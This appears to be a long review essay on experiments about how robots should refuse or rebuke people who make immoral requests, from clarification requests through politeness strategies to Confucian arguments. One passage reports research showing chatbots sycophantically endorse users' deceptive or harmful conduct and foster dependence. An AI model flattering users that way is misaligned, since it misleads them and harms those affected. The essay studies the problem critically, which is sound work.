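Someone who thought the odds were 10 to 1 against an effect and then saw a Bayes factor of 100 should now think they are 10 to 1 in favour. A Bayes factor below 1 is evidence against the effect, so a value of 0.2 means the data were five times as probable if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call values above 100 "decisive" or "extreme" evidence.

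A big enough sample can produce a large Bayes factor even when the effect is tiny. A large Bayes factor also doesn't identify the cause of the effect. The first experiment had no control group, so participants might have raised their ratings simply because being asked the same question twice made them think their answer should change.

In *Robot*, Jackson and Williams (2018) dealt with this problem by adding a control group. Of their 60 participants, 31 read an exchange about destroying a computer, much like the one in the first experiment. The other 29 read the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy". Both groups rated the permissibility of destroying a computer before and after reading. The ratings rose more in the group that read about destruction, with a Bayes factor of 106.8, so the difference can't be due to the repeated questions or to clarification requests in general.

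In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams ran a more realistic test, showing 58 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. In the first video, Pepper tells a man that a colleague's experiment has been running all night on one of the computers. In the second, the man tells Pepper either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over, and Pepper asks which one. Again, the ratings for knocking over a computer rose more among people who saw the harmful request, with a Bayes factor of 309.6. The difference between the groups was about one standard deviation, which psychologists regard as large. But each group had only 29 people, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% credible interval of about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

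Participants who read the text imagined giving the order themselves, whereas those who watched the video saw someone else give it. Jackson and Williams compared the participants in each format who had been shown a harmful request, and found that the data were about three times as probable if the format made no difference as if it did. They suggest that a robot may influence bystanders as much as the person it is talking to. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, and the experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether participants could see the robot.

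Participants in these experiments did not interact directly with a robot. Jackson's *Toward Morally Sensitive Robotic Communication* (2019) described plans for experiments in which people would interact directly with a robot that refused or reprimanded them. However, the chapter on clarification requests in Jackson's dissertation, *Agency and Influence* (2022), contains only the controlled text experiment and the video experiment. We therefore don't know whether people who raise their permissibility ratings would also be more willing to damage a computer.

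### The person's request or the robot's reply

A more serious weakness of the two controlled experiments is that their groups differed in what the person said as well as in what the robot replied. People in one group watched a man casually tell a robot to knock over a colleague's computer, and this alone might have suggested that doing so was acceptable in that laboratory. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this possibility and note that merely thinking about the act again could also have changed the ratings. To show that the robot's question was responsible, an experimenter has to keep the request the same and change only the reply.

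In a later experiment in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, eighty people watched a worker arrive at an empty office, decide that he deserved a bonus and ask the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. Some participants saw Pepper ask whether he meant the green box or the red one, while the others saw it say that it could not steal either box because stealing is forbidden. Those who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible (Bayes factor 18.7). They also rated the robot's reply as more appropriate and the robot as more intelligent.

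This is the best evidence that the reply itself makes a difference. However, participants gave no ratings before the video, so we can't tell whether the question made theft seem more permissible or the refusal made it seem less so. The paper therefore concludes that the refusal reinforced the norm or at least avoided weakening it. The video also stopped before the worker answered the robot's question, so participants never saw whether the robot would refuse.

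The table gives the Bayes factors from the four experiments for participants' own view of the act and their estimate of the robot's view.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Own view | Robot's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text experiment | 47 | Before and after the robot's question | 1,069 | 1,319 |
| Controlled text experiment | 60 | "Destroy" and "inspect" | 106.8 | 9,398 |
| Computer video | 58 | "Knock over" and "inspect" | 309.6 | 331.1 |
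| Cash box video | 80 | Question and refusal | 18.7 | 12,924 |

In every case, the evidence that people changed their minds about the robot is stronger than the evidence that they changed their own moral judgement, although the two are close in the computer video. We would expect this if people first infer that the robot is willing to do the act and only then, in some cases, reconsider whether it is permissible.

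It is also unclear what participants reconsider. Jackson and Williams mention three things they might have inferred: that destroying important equipment is permissible, that the robot knew the computers weren't important, or that its creator had a good reason to let it destroy computers. Only the first weakens a norm. Someone who makes the second inference still believes that destroying important equipment is wrong, and has changed her mind only about the facts. Similarly, a resident's daughter who overhears the care-home robot ask "the ground floor or both floors?" might conclude that the home tolerates false records, or that the round took place. Both conclusions would be harmful, but the ratings don't distinguish between them. The researchers could have learned more by asking participants whether they still thought the computers were valuable.

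These effects may also not be specific to robots. Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, say they collected no data on whether a person who gave the same replies would have more or less influence. A human assistant who asked "which one?" might have the same effect, or a stronger one.

### Whether objections change what people do

All of these results are ratings that people gave within minutes of reading or watching an exchange. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2014) put participants in charge of a robot to find out whether its objections can affect what people do. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, describes this experiment and the studies that followed it.

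Participants told a small Nao robot to knock over towers of coloured soda cans. When they first met the robot, it was finishing the red tower. It knocked over the other towers when told to, but it protested when they chose the red one. If they insisted, it kept protesting and eventually acted distressed, but it obeyed after three repeated requests. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so it made no moral decisions of its own.

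Nearly all the participants who chose the red tower while others were still standing responded to the first protest by sending the robot to a different tower. Those who came back to the red tower usually repeated the order to knock it down. But roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests, and so left the red tower standing.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on a particular kind of robot. People also gave way when the protesting robot was not the one that had built the tower. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) found no significant difference in behaviour between people who dealt with a humanoid robot and those who dealt with a non-humanoid one, though these were initial results and a small difference could have been missed. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz) found evidence that the protest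 also dissuaded people when the robot communicated by text rather than speech.

These experiments are good evidence that an objection can stop someone from doing something, but weaker evidence about moral objections, because knocking over a tower of cans doesn't violate any obvious moral norm. The robot was pleading for a tower that it or another robot had built, and participants may have stopped out of pity or embarrassment. The protest also combined words with a show of distress. The robot blamed nobody, so the experiments don't show whether "You are wrong to ask me that" would work better than "Please don't" or a calm refusal to continue.

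In the care home, a show of distress would also mislead the aide about the robot's state if it feels nothing. She might leave the record alone tonight for the robot's sake, without thinking about the residents.

Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015), in *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, studied a robot that criticised people for how they treated each other. The 114 participants worked on a problem in 57 teams, and during the task each team experienced either a hostile remark about the work or a personal attack. In half of the conditions, the robot then tried to repair the damage with replies that Jackson describes as humorous rebukes.

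After a personal attack, the robot's intervention made the teams more aware of the conflict, which they would otherwise have tended to suppress. This awareness could be valuable, since people who pretend not to have heard an insult may seem to accept it. But the finding doesn't show that the robot restored good relations or that rebukes make teams work better. A team that recognises an insult may deal with it and move on, or it may spend the rest of the session feeling awkward.

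Another experiment measured how carefully people worked after a robot reminded them of an obligation. Wen, Kim and colleagues, in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, had 119 people count the words "a", "an" and "the" in pages of a book. A Nao robot on video then reminded them that they should provide good data, either because they were accepting payment or because that is what a good research participant does. Half of them had to spend at least three minutes writing about what the robot had said and at least three more writing about how convincing it was. Everyone then did a second counting task.

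People who had written about the reminder made an average of 3.6 fewer errors than in the first task, compared with 0.2 fewer for the others. The Bayes factor for the effect of reflection was 34.8, while the reason the robot gave seemed to make no difference. Everyone received a reminder, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder itself helped. Having to write for six minutes may also have made people think the researchers were serious about quality. Still, the result suggests that we shouldn't expect much from a single sentence from a robot if the listener has no time to think about it, as is likely for the aide in the middle of a shift.

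### Chatbots that side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

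This supports part of Jackson and Williams's claim, with far more participants and with conflicts that mattered to the people involved. A machine's reply can change how people judge conduct, including their own. The finding probably applies to some conversations with robots that use such models to speak. If the aide told the care-home robot about the skipped round and it assured her that anyone would have done the same, she might well become less willing to admit it to the night nurse.

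The finding applies less clearly to a request for clarification. The chatbots told users that they were right, whereas Pepper only asked which computer the man meant. The users had also come for advice, so they had a reason to take the reply as an opinion about their conduct. The aide is giving an instruction and may pay little attention to the robot's opinion. Unlike a private chat, however, a robot in a shared room can affect people who are not part of the conversation.

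People prefer agreeable chatbots, and they may prefer agreeable robots too. A manufacturer that adjusted the care-home robot according to how much staff liked its replies might therefore gradually remove the objections that protect residents.

### Refusing without blaming

The evidence gives designers a good reason to make a robot consider whether a request is permissible before asking about the details. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* describes an algorithm that does this. If every version of the request would be wrong, the robot should refuse rather than ask which version the person meant. A robot that says nothing about morality to avoid seeming judgemental may seem to approve.

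None of this shows that the robot should also tell the aide she is at fault. In the cash box experiment, Pepper refused and said that stealing was forbidden, but it didn't criticise the worker for asking. That reply was enough to produce lower permissibility ratings than the question did.

In the most relevant experiment, which Briggs and colleagues summarise, Pepper objected to every request. A board-game player asked it either for a hint or to check whether there was money in another player's wallet. Pepper replied either with a pointed question about whether the player should be asking or with a rebuke such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" The 58 participants thought looking in the wallet was much less permissible than giving a hint, but the type of reply made no detectable difference to these ratings. Briggs and colleagues suspect this is because neither reply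 implied that the robot would eventually comply. The type of reply did affect how harsh and how likeable the robot seemed, which is relevant to how severe a rebuke should be.

The result isn't conclusive. The pointed question was itself a mild criticism, so the experiment did not compare a rebuke with a refusal without criticism. Each participant also saw all four combinations of request and reply, and may have settled on a view of the wallet request before seeing the second reply to it. But if blame were much better than gentler objections at making people see an act as wrong, we would expect some sign of that in the results.

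A better experiment would give everyone the same request and vary only the robot's reply: a question about details, a bare refusal, a refusal that states the norm, or a rebuke. To show whether each reply strengthens or weakens the norm, it would measure participants' judgements beforehand and include a group in which the robot says nothing. Each participant would then fill in a record alone, and the experimenters would count the false entries.

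## How severe a robot's rebuke should be

The care-home robot could object to the aide's request by asking "Are you sure I should enter that?" or by saying "You are putting people in danger, and you know it." Both replies object to the same thing, but the second is much harsher. Most researchers who study such replies recommend proportionality, or matching the severity of the reply to the severity of the violation. Wen and Williams discuss how to model that match mathematically. Experimenters have mostly studied the simpler question of how people rate milder and harsher replies from a robot.

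### Face threat

Researchers usually describe severity in terms taken from Brown and Levinson's book *Politeness* (1987). A person's public self-image, or face, has two sides. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and negative face is the wish to be left free to act. The face threat of an utterance is how much it damages either one. An order threatens the negative face of the person who receives it. A refusal on moral grounds threatens the positive face of the person who gave the order, because it expresses disapproval of what she wanted. The threat also depends on the speakers' relative power and how well they know each other.

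People have four broad strategies for saying something face-threatening. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, wrote a robot's reply to an improper request for each of them:

- **Bald on record** means saying it plainly: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- **Positive politeness** appeals to the listener's wish to belong, often through familiarity or teasing. The robot called the listener "friend" and asked, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
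- **Negative politeness** respects the listener's wish not to be imposed on, through formality, apologies and general rules. The robot apologised, mentioned its duty and said that "on this team, we don't ask such things."
- **Off record** means hiding the criticism in vague wording: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

Mott and colleagues class the bald-on-record and negative-politeness replies as direct and the other two as indirect, but a reply can be direct without blaming anyone. Only the bald-on-record reply openly condemns anything, and it condemns the request rather than the person. The negative-politeness reply is almost as clear, but it only states a norm, as the care-home robot does when it tells the aide what the record is for. An experimenter can therefore compare direct and indirect replies without testing blame.

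### The hint and the wallet

*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) tested proportionality in the board-game experiment mentioned earlier. Pepper has been teaching two students to play Battleship, a game in which each player hides ships from the other. While one student is out taking a phone call, the other asks Pepper for a hint or asks it to look in someone's wallet. Pepper answers with either a pointed question or a rebuke. The question is indirect ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?"). The rebuke comes fairly close to blame, since it finds fault with the student for asking.

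The 58 participants rated all four combinations on scales from 0 to 100. On the harshness scale, 50 meant that the reply was exactly harsh enough. The table gives the results, with Bayes factors in brackets.

| Request | Reply | Harshness | Robot's likeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right (1.4) | No clear change |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh (88,850) | Fell (96) |
| Wallet | Question | Not harsh enough (2.7) | No clear change |
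| Wallet | Rebuke | About right (3.0) | No clear change |

The pattern is what proportionality predicts, but only the results for rebuking the student over the hint are strong. The other Bayes factors for harshness are so small that they hardly count as evidence. The type of reply made no difference to how serious participants thought the violation was or to their permissibility ratings.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that it is better for a designer to make a robot's response too mild than too harsh. The rebuke made Pepper less likeable when the request was minor, while the mild question did no detectable damage even when the request was serious.

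Pepper's average likeability fell after all four combinations, although only one drop was clear, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that people like a robot better for rebuking someone. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues later summarised the result in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* as showing that replies whose politeness doesn't match the violation can make a robot less likeable. That summary is too broad, because the overly mild reply had no clear effect.

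Even the claim that the rebuke made the robot less likeable only for the hint is less certain than it looks from the table. The data were about 1.5 times as probable if the rebuke affected likeability equally for both requests as if its effect differed. So we can't tell whether people mind a rebuke less when the violation is serious.

Asking for a hint was also a poor choice for the minor violation. In earlier tests by the same researchers, people disagreed widely about whether giving a hint was permissible. Someone who sees nothing wrong with asking for one will think the rebuke is mistaken rather than too severe. A request to move one of the other player's ships would have been a better test, since nearly everyone would agree that it was cheating and that it hardly mattered.

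The advice to err toward mildness makes sense if the designer's main concern is that people will dislike the robot. But in the care home, too mild a reply may leave the aide thinking the false entry is a small matter, and a resident could then get a second dose or none. Jackson and colleagues themselves warn that an overly polite refusal of a flagrantly immoral order could seem to condone it, though the permissibility ratings in their experiment showed no sign of this.

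### Direct wording and bounded proportionality

Mott and colleagues tested their four replies on 31 people from a university community. Each participant played Riley, who is building a circuit with a colleague called Sam and a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot for one of four things:

- to hand over the code Sam needs to collect his pay
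- to take five minutes off the team's recorded time
- to agree that Sam is unqualified
- to play a prank by pretending not to recognise Sam.

Each participant heard every reply to every kind of request. *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 200 people online, each of whom watched four short videos.

Both groups rated asking for the pay code as the worst request (5.86 out of 7 in the laboratory and 6.52 online) and the prank as the least bad (3.78 and 3.57). They rated cheating on the time and insulting Sam about equally wrong, at a little over 5. The next table gives their average ratings of the replies, with the laboratory figure first. All scales run from 1 to 7. On the scale for fit, 4 means the reply was as harsh as the request deserved, and lower numbers mean it was too polite.

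| Reply | Harshness | Fit | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | 4.95 / 3.83 | 4.02 / 3.75 | 5.32 / 5.17 | 5.11 / 5.76 |
| Positive politeness | 3.27 / 3.18 | 3.30 / 3.39 | 4.12 / 4.63 | 4.62 / 5.24 |
| Negative politeness | 2.19 / 2.25 | 2.77 / 2.90 | 5.00 / 5.13 | 5.85 / 6.14 |
| Off record | 2.93 / 3.13 | 2.89 / 3.35 | 3.65 / 4.05 | 4.62 / 5.14 |

In both studies, participants thought the two direct replies were more likely to work than the two indirect ones, and that the formal, apologetic reply was the most appropriate. According to the theory, the off-record reply should have been the gentlest, but people found it about as harsh as the teasing one. Mott and colleagues suspect that it sounded passive-aggressive coming from a robot.

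They recommend a policy they call bounded proportionality, in which a robot matches the severity of its rebuke to the violation but always speaks directly, without hints or familiar banter. It would plainly condemn a request if the harm was material, as with the pay code, and use the formal reply if the harm was emotional, as with the insult. The care-home robot would tell the aide outright that a false entry is wrong. If she made fun of a colleague, it would say that staff don't talk about one another that way.

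The evidence for the restriction to direct wording is fairly good, but one weakness is that neither of the two indirect replies clearly refused the request. One online participant complained that Riley couldn't have known whether the robot meant yes or no. Participants may have wanted a clear answer more than they disliked familiarity. Nobody in these experiments heard a reply that was both familiar and clear, such as "Sorry, friend, but no, that would be cheating."

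The evidence for adjusting severity is weaker. In the laboratory, participants rated the formal reply as much more appropriate than the blunt one when Riley insulted Sam (5.68 against 4.45), but rated the two about equally when Riley wanted the pay code (5.87 against 5.77). That supports choosing the reply to suit the request. Online, the effectiveness of the replies didn't depend on the request, and the evidence on appropriateness was inconclusive. If the formal reply is as effective as the blunt one and more appropriate whatever the request, a designer could use it every time. The recommended policy also treats cheating and insults differently, although people judged them equally wrong, so it depends more on the kind of harm than on its severity.

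Mott and colleagues expected people to see the robot as most proportionate when it saved its harshest replies for the worst requests. They found evidence against any benefit from such matching beyond the separate effects of the request and the reply. The data were about 10 times as probable without this benefit in the laboratory and 22 times as probable online. They conclude that matching did not make the robot seem more proportionate, but suggest that their requests may have been too similar in severity.

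This test probably could not have detected what it was meant to detect. If people compare how harsh a reply is with how wrong the request was, a harsher reply will raise the fit rating by the same amount for every request, and a worse request will lower it by the same amount for every reply. No special benefit will appear, even though everyone is judging by proportionality. Jackson and colleagues found this pattern in their harshness ratings and took it as support for proportionality.

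We can roughly estimate how well each reply fits each request by adding up the separate effects in the online study. For the pay code, the worst request, the blunt reply would score about 3.2. That reply is the harshest, and its score is closer to the ideal of 4 than any other reply's. For the prank, the mildest request, the blunt reply would score about 4.3, and the softer teasing reply would be slightly closer to the ideal at 3.9. This is the pattern we would expect if a rebuke should be proportionate to the request.

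The online participants didn't find even "Your request is unacceptable" harsh. Its average rating of 3.83 was slightly on the polite side of the scale, so the studies can't show how people react when a robot is severe. Participants also rated the formal reply as the most appropriate, even though they thought it was more polite than the requests deserved. Apparently, they didn't believe a robot should be as hard on people as their conduct deserves.

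### Saying "I can't" instead of "I won't"

People often soften a refusal by claiming they can't do what was asked. A robot could do this too, sometimes truthfully. Hanson and colleagues (2025) asked 97 Americans how a robot should refuse when a request is both wrong and beyond its abilities. In their videos, someone tells a small Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants had already learned that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible.

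Each participant saw three of the nine requests and chose a favourite reply to each, making 291 choices in all. They chose a moral reason alone 132 times, a moral reason together with the robot's inability 126 times, a bare "I cannot do that" 20 times, and inability alone 13 times. These preferences did not depend on how wrong or how difficult the request was. The data were more than 7,000 times as probable if neither mattered.

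Those who wanted only the moral reason said that the robot's poor aim was irrelevant, or that mentioning it weakened the objection. Those who wanted both reasons thought that people should know what the robot can do, or that people would give up sooner if they knew it couldn't comply. So if the medicine record is locked for the night, the care-home robot may tell the aide, but that shouldn't be the only reason it gives.

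This experiment doesn't test blame, because the robot said that its own act would be wrong, given the effect on the sleeping woman, and never said that the speaker was at fault for asking. Its moral reasons were all about harm or rudeness, not the speaker's role as a friend or colleague. Since participants only chose the reply they preferred, we also don't know which reply would be most likely to stop someone from asking again.

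### Authority, surveillance and reporting

The same words can be more or less severe depending on what the robot can do to the listener. Mott and colleagues asked their 200 online participants what else they would want to know before judging the robot in a real workplace. Sixteen asked about its authority over the workers, for instance whether it was "like a manager or supervisor." About 20 asked what data it collected and who would see them. Some asked whether it would report Riley to a superior or tell Sam when he came back.

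Others worried about the people behind the robot. Seventeen participants mentioned its power to enforce its designers' norms, and about 15 mentioned its creators' values and possible biases. About 65 asked how the robot took account of context, including Riley's history. One said a first offence called for a politer reply than a repeated one.

These are small shares of the sample, but the question was open-ended and did not mention surveillance or authority, so more people might well have shared the concerns if the researchers had asked about them directly. Mott and colleagues conclude that designers should deal with such risks before they perfect the robot's wording, because a robot cannot respond to violations without observing and remembering what people do.

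In the care home, the robot's formal reminder might sound gentle to a visitor. If the aide knows that the robot sends a transcript to the managers every morning, she may hear the reminder as the start of a disciplinary case. A designer who measures only how polite the reminder is would miss most of what makes it severe. The managers could reduce the threat by telling staff exactly what the robot records and reports, though they might have a duty to act on some of it, such as a missed round of medicine.

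### What people want a rebuke to achieve

Mott and Williams (2023) instead asked people to explain their judgements. Forty people online imagined their first day as a "Robot Behavior Designer" for a team of humans and robots. In the scenario, a man on the team makes sexist remarks, and the robots respond by apologising, attacking him or arguing with him. *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (Mott, 2024) gives a fuller account of the answers.

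Participants of different ages, genders and professions largely agreed that the robot's reply should help the man reflect and improve. They criticised both attacks and apologies for failing to do this. One said an attack "is just going to end the conversation instead of getting at the why." An apology doesn't correct him, and it shifts the blame onto the robot. Several participants worried more about bystanders, since women on the team might conclude from the apology that such remarks were acceptable.

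Some thought a robot could be harsher than usual if the man was clearly not going to learn anything, since nothing would be lost by being blunt, or if harshness would protect the dignity of the person he had insulted or of others in the room. On this view, the right severity depends on how bad the violation was, whether the wrongdoer will listen, and who else is present.

They disagreed about who should deliver the rebuke. Some thought everyone on a team shares the responsibility, while others reserved it for leaders. One man believed that ignoring an issue at work is as bad as the original mistake, but he didn't think people would want a robot they had paid for to challenge their beliefs.

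Mott and Williams deliberately showed participants replies that were too harsh or too soft and asked whether they were appropriate, which probably led some participants to agree that such replies are bad. The idea that a rebuke should teach seems to have come from the participants themselves. It fits Fricker's account of communicative blame, which aims at a shared understanding of the wrong. But it is a view about the purpose of rebukes, and the study doesn't show that people learn from a robot's rebukes.

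### Sexist abuse and the robot's gender

Voice assistants with female voices often respond meekly to insults. Two studies examined what happens when a female-presenting robot answers back. Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, showed videos to 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school. A Furhat robot called Sara encourages two students to study robotics and says it would especially like to work with girls, because the future is "too important to be left to men." The male student swears at Sara and says that girls belong in the kitchen. (Younger pupils saw a version in which he only calls the robot stupid.) Sara then gives one of three replies:

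- It declines to engage: "I won't respond to that."
- It gives a reason: "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots."
- It counterattacks by calling him an idiot and saying it wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

Girls found Sara most credible when it gave a reason, less credible when it counterattacked, and least credible when it declined to engage. Boys' credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the replies. After the counterattack, girls' interest in learning about robotics fell from 2.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 4. Winkle and colleagues suggest that some girls may have seen Sara as an authority figure humiliating a pupil and imagined being in his place.

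Boys who heard the reasoned reply became slightly less inclined to believe that girls find computer science harder (1.41, down from 1.66). This is weak evidence that the reply reduced prejudice, because the researchers made about two dozen such before-and-after comparisons, and one or two could easily reach significance by chance. They also did not test whether the change was larger than among boys who heard the other replies.

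The following year, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults at universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan (*Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*). The reasoned reply again made Sara more credible than declining to engage did (Bayes factor 7.9), with no sign that this depended on the participants' country or gender. None of the replies noticeably changed the participants' gender biases. Winkle and colleagues write in their discussion that the reasoned reply also beat the counterattack, but the evidence for this in their own analysis was inconclusive.

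The researchers also asked participants which general type of response Sara should give. The most popular choice in all three countries was to show understanding without apologising, with support ranging from 43% of Japanese men to 82% of American women. No Swedish or American woman chose an apologetic reply, but about a quarter of Japanese women did.

A reasoned reply wasn't among the options, so this doesn't mean that people prefer understanding to reasoned criticism. The examples of the winning type were also very mild. In one, the robot tells the man that it understands why he might feel that way. A reply like that contains no criticism, and bystanders might take it as sympathy for his views.

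Neither study tested a blame-laden rebuke. The reasoned reply corrected a false claim about teams, and the counterattack insulted the man. A rebuke would have told him that he had demeaned the girls in the room and was wrong to do so. It could have been calmer than the counterattack and still found more fault with him than the reasoned reply did. The counterattack's poor effect on girls' interest is therefore a reason to avoid insults, but it provides little evidence about the effects of blame.

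The robot's apparent gender may change how severe a reply seems. Winkle and colleagues describe a study by Jackson and others in which people found it more acceptable for male robots than for female ones to refuse improper orders, and more acceptable for robots to challenge men than women. Staff might find the care-home robot's rebukes harsher in a woman's voice than in a man's.

Setting the severity by such ratings would make female-sounding robots more deferential, and so reinforce the expectation behind the ratings. A designer could instead give every robot the same reply and accept that some people will like it less. The studies with Sara suggest that the loss may be small, since giving a reason made a female-presenting robot more credible overall. They can't show whether a male-presenting robot would have gained more, because participants saw only Sara.

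## The Confucian case for rebukes, and the objection from shame

Experiments on severity mostly record what people think of a robot that has just criticised someone. Zhu and colleagues are more interested in what the criticism does to the person who receives it. They turn to Confucian ethics because its central concern is self-cultivation, the lifelong work of becoming a better person. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

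1. A robot's response to a proposed norm violation can strengthen or weaken the norm among the people around it.
2. A robot that works closely with people occupies a role among them that resembles a friend's.
3. A good friend remonstrates with someone who is about to do wrong, even if it is impolite to do so.
4. Rebukes can help people develop the virtue of reciprocity and what Confucians call the heart of shame.
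5. So a morally competent robot must be able to rebuke people, and must sometimes do so at the expense of politeness.

The experiments on clarification requests give the first premise some support, but a robot could also protect the norm by refusing and explaining why, so the case for blame in particular has to rest on the other premises.

### Roles and friends

Zhu and colleagues rely on Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont's role ethics, a recent interpretation of Confucianism. On this view, a person is "the totality of roles" she lives in relation to specific other people, rather than an individual who happens to have relationships. The word "father" describes how a man is related to his daughter and implies what he ought to do for her. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian Robot Ethics*, add that he learns to be a good father by dealing with his daughter, not by reading books. A designer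 who took this approach to the care-home robot would start from what a good colleague owes the aide and the residents.

Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, sketch how a robot could represent norms of this kind. Each norm has the form

R ∧ C ⇒ A

where R lists the people involved and their roles, C describes the circumstances, and A is an action that suits those roles. For example, if X is a police officer on duty and Y is a driver who is speeding, then X can give Y a ticket. Each part also has a lower and an upper probability, since the robot may not be sure who holds which role. The scheme is less of a departure than it may seem, because Malle and colleagues already include people's roles in the context of a norm.

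The Confucian classics single out five relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Williams and colleagues think that only friendship clearly applies to robots. They propose replacing the other four with owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, and teammate and teammate.

This list casts doubt on the second premise. The care-home robot belongs to the home and takes instructions from the staff, so it is more a possession and a subordinate than a friend. Zhu and colleagues concede that a son's rebukes to his father may be ineffective or unwelcome because of the father's power, but reply that robots rarely act as sons. However, robots very often act as subordinates, and they face a similar difference in power.

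A Confucian could answer that subordinates also have a duty to speak up. Confucians expect ministers to remonstrate with rulers, and the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, allows a son to do so gently with his parents. This is a good answer, but it supports respectful objection better than blame-laden rebukes.

Zhu and colleagues noted in 2019 that Confucian friendship also involves a hierarchy of moral excellence, and that Confucius advised against befriending anyone who is not one's equal. They inferred that people should look for robots that can make them better. By the same reasoning, though, the aide should not accept the care-home robot as a friend unless it is at least her moral equal. The 2020 argument goes further than the 2019 paper, which said only that a robot might be justified in blaming someone once their relationship had become as trustworthy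 as a friendship.

### How a rebuke is supposed to improve someone

Reciprocity (*shu*) is the virtue of not doing to others what you would not want them to do to you. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu prefers this negative version of the Golden Rule because people agree more about what they don't want than about what they want. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when someone asks a robot to humiliate another person, a rebuke might lead the requester to reflect that she wouldn't want to be treated that way. The aide might likewise consider how she would feel if somebody had invented entries in her own mother's record.

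The idea of the heart of shame comes from Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE. He thought that everyone is born with four ethical tendencies, and that the tendency to feel shame can grow into righteousness. Confucians treat shame as partly physical. When the robot blames the aide, she may blush and sweat, and her heart may beat faster. Zhu and colleagues think that these reactions are crucial to moral growth and that deliberate reasoning can't easily capture them. If all goes well, she will learn to examine her own conduct and blame herself, so she will need the robot less and less.

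This may describe some people well, but it leaves few cases in which a rebuke would help. Confucians distinguish the exemplary person, who treats blame as a chance to improve, from the petty person, who looks for someone else to blame. Zhu and colleagues also accept that a reflective person may find a polite hint more persuasive than a strong rebuke. So an exemplary aide needs only the hint, while a petty one will blame the pharmacy or the robot. A rebuke would mainly help people in between, and the robot would have to work out who they are.

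Williams and colleagues, who include three of the four people who made the rebuke argument, suggested in the same year that a robot might encourage more self-reflection with a question than with a rebuke. If they are right, the fourth premise is a reason to ask the aide "Would you want the night nurse to rely on that?" rather than tell her that she is at fault. A defender of rebukes could reply that some people ignore questions, so the robot needs something stronger to fall back on. This is reasonable, but it makes the rebuke a last resort.

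Zhu and colleagues also appeal to Liu's principle that a robot must help people in their pursuit of moral improvement and refuse to help with projects that produce immorality. This supports refusing the aide but doesn't clearly support blaming her. The principle is also the last of three, and the duty to help people improve applies only when it doesn't conflict with the other two. The first requires the robot to fulfil its assigned role, and the second forbids it to act in the ways people would most dislike when it has other options. A rebuke in front of the residents might be close to what the aide would dislike most, and a quiet correction is nearly always an option.

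### When to hold back

Zhu and colleagues don't want robots to rebuke people constantly. They take from Wang Fuzhi, a seventeenth-century Confucian, the idea that a selfish desire fades if blame follows as soon as it arises. They also quote a remark in the *Analects* against censuring what is past. A robot should therefore rebuke someone when she makes an improper request rather than after the harm is done. In the care home, this would mean objecting to the false entry and not dwelling on the skipped round. The robot might still have to tell the night nurse about the skipped round, but for the residents' safety rather than the aide's moral education.

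A second condition is that the rebuke should be likely to do some good. A Confucian friend blames someone only if he expects it to help her reflect and grow. This rules out some uses of blame that other philosophers value, such as protesting on behalf of a victim when the wrongdoer will clearly not listen. If the aide has laughed off the same rebuke ten times, on this view the robot should stop rebuking her but keep refusing.

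Confucians also hold that we owe more care to those close to us than to strangers, and Zhu and colleagues expect a robot to be less concerned with a stranger's moral growth than with a teammate's. The robot also knows less about a stranger. It is sensible that closeness may affect how the robot criticises someone, but the robot should make the entry regardless, because a temporary worker on her first shift can endanger the residents as much as a colleague of five years can.

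### Is the ability to rebuke a sign of moral agency?

Zhu and colleagues say that the ability to rebuke "can and should be considered as one criterion" for a robot's level of artificial moral agency. They give little separate argument for this, and as it stands the criterion is too easy to meet. The managers could install a loudspeaker that played "You are about to falsify this record, and you know that is wrong" whenever anyone opened the medicine record. It would meet the criterion even though it would play the same rebuke to an honest nurse recording a real dose.

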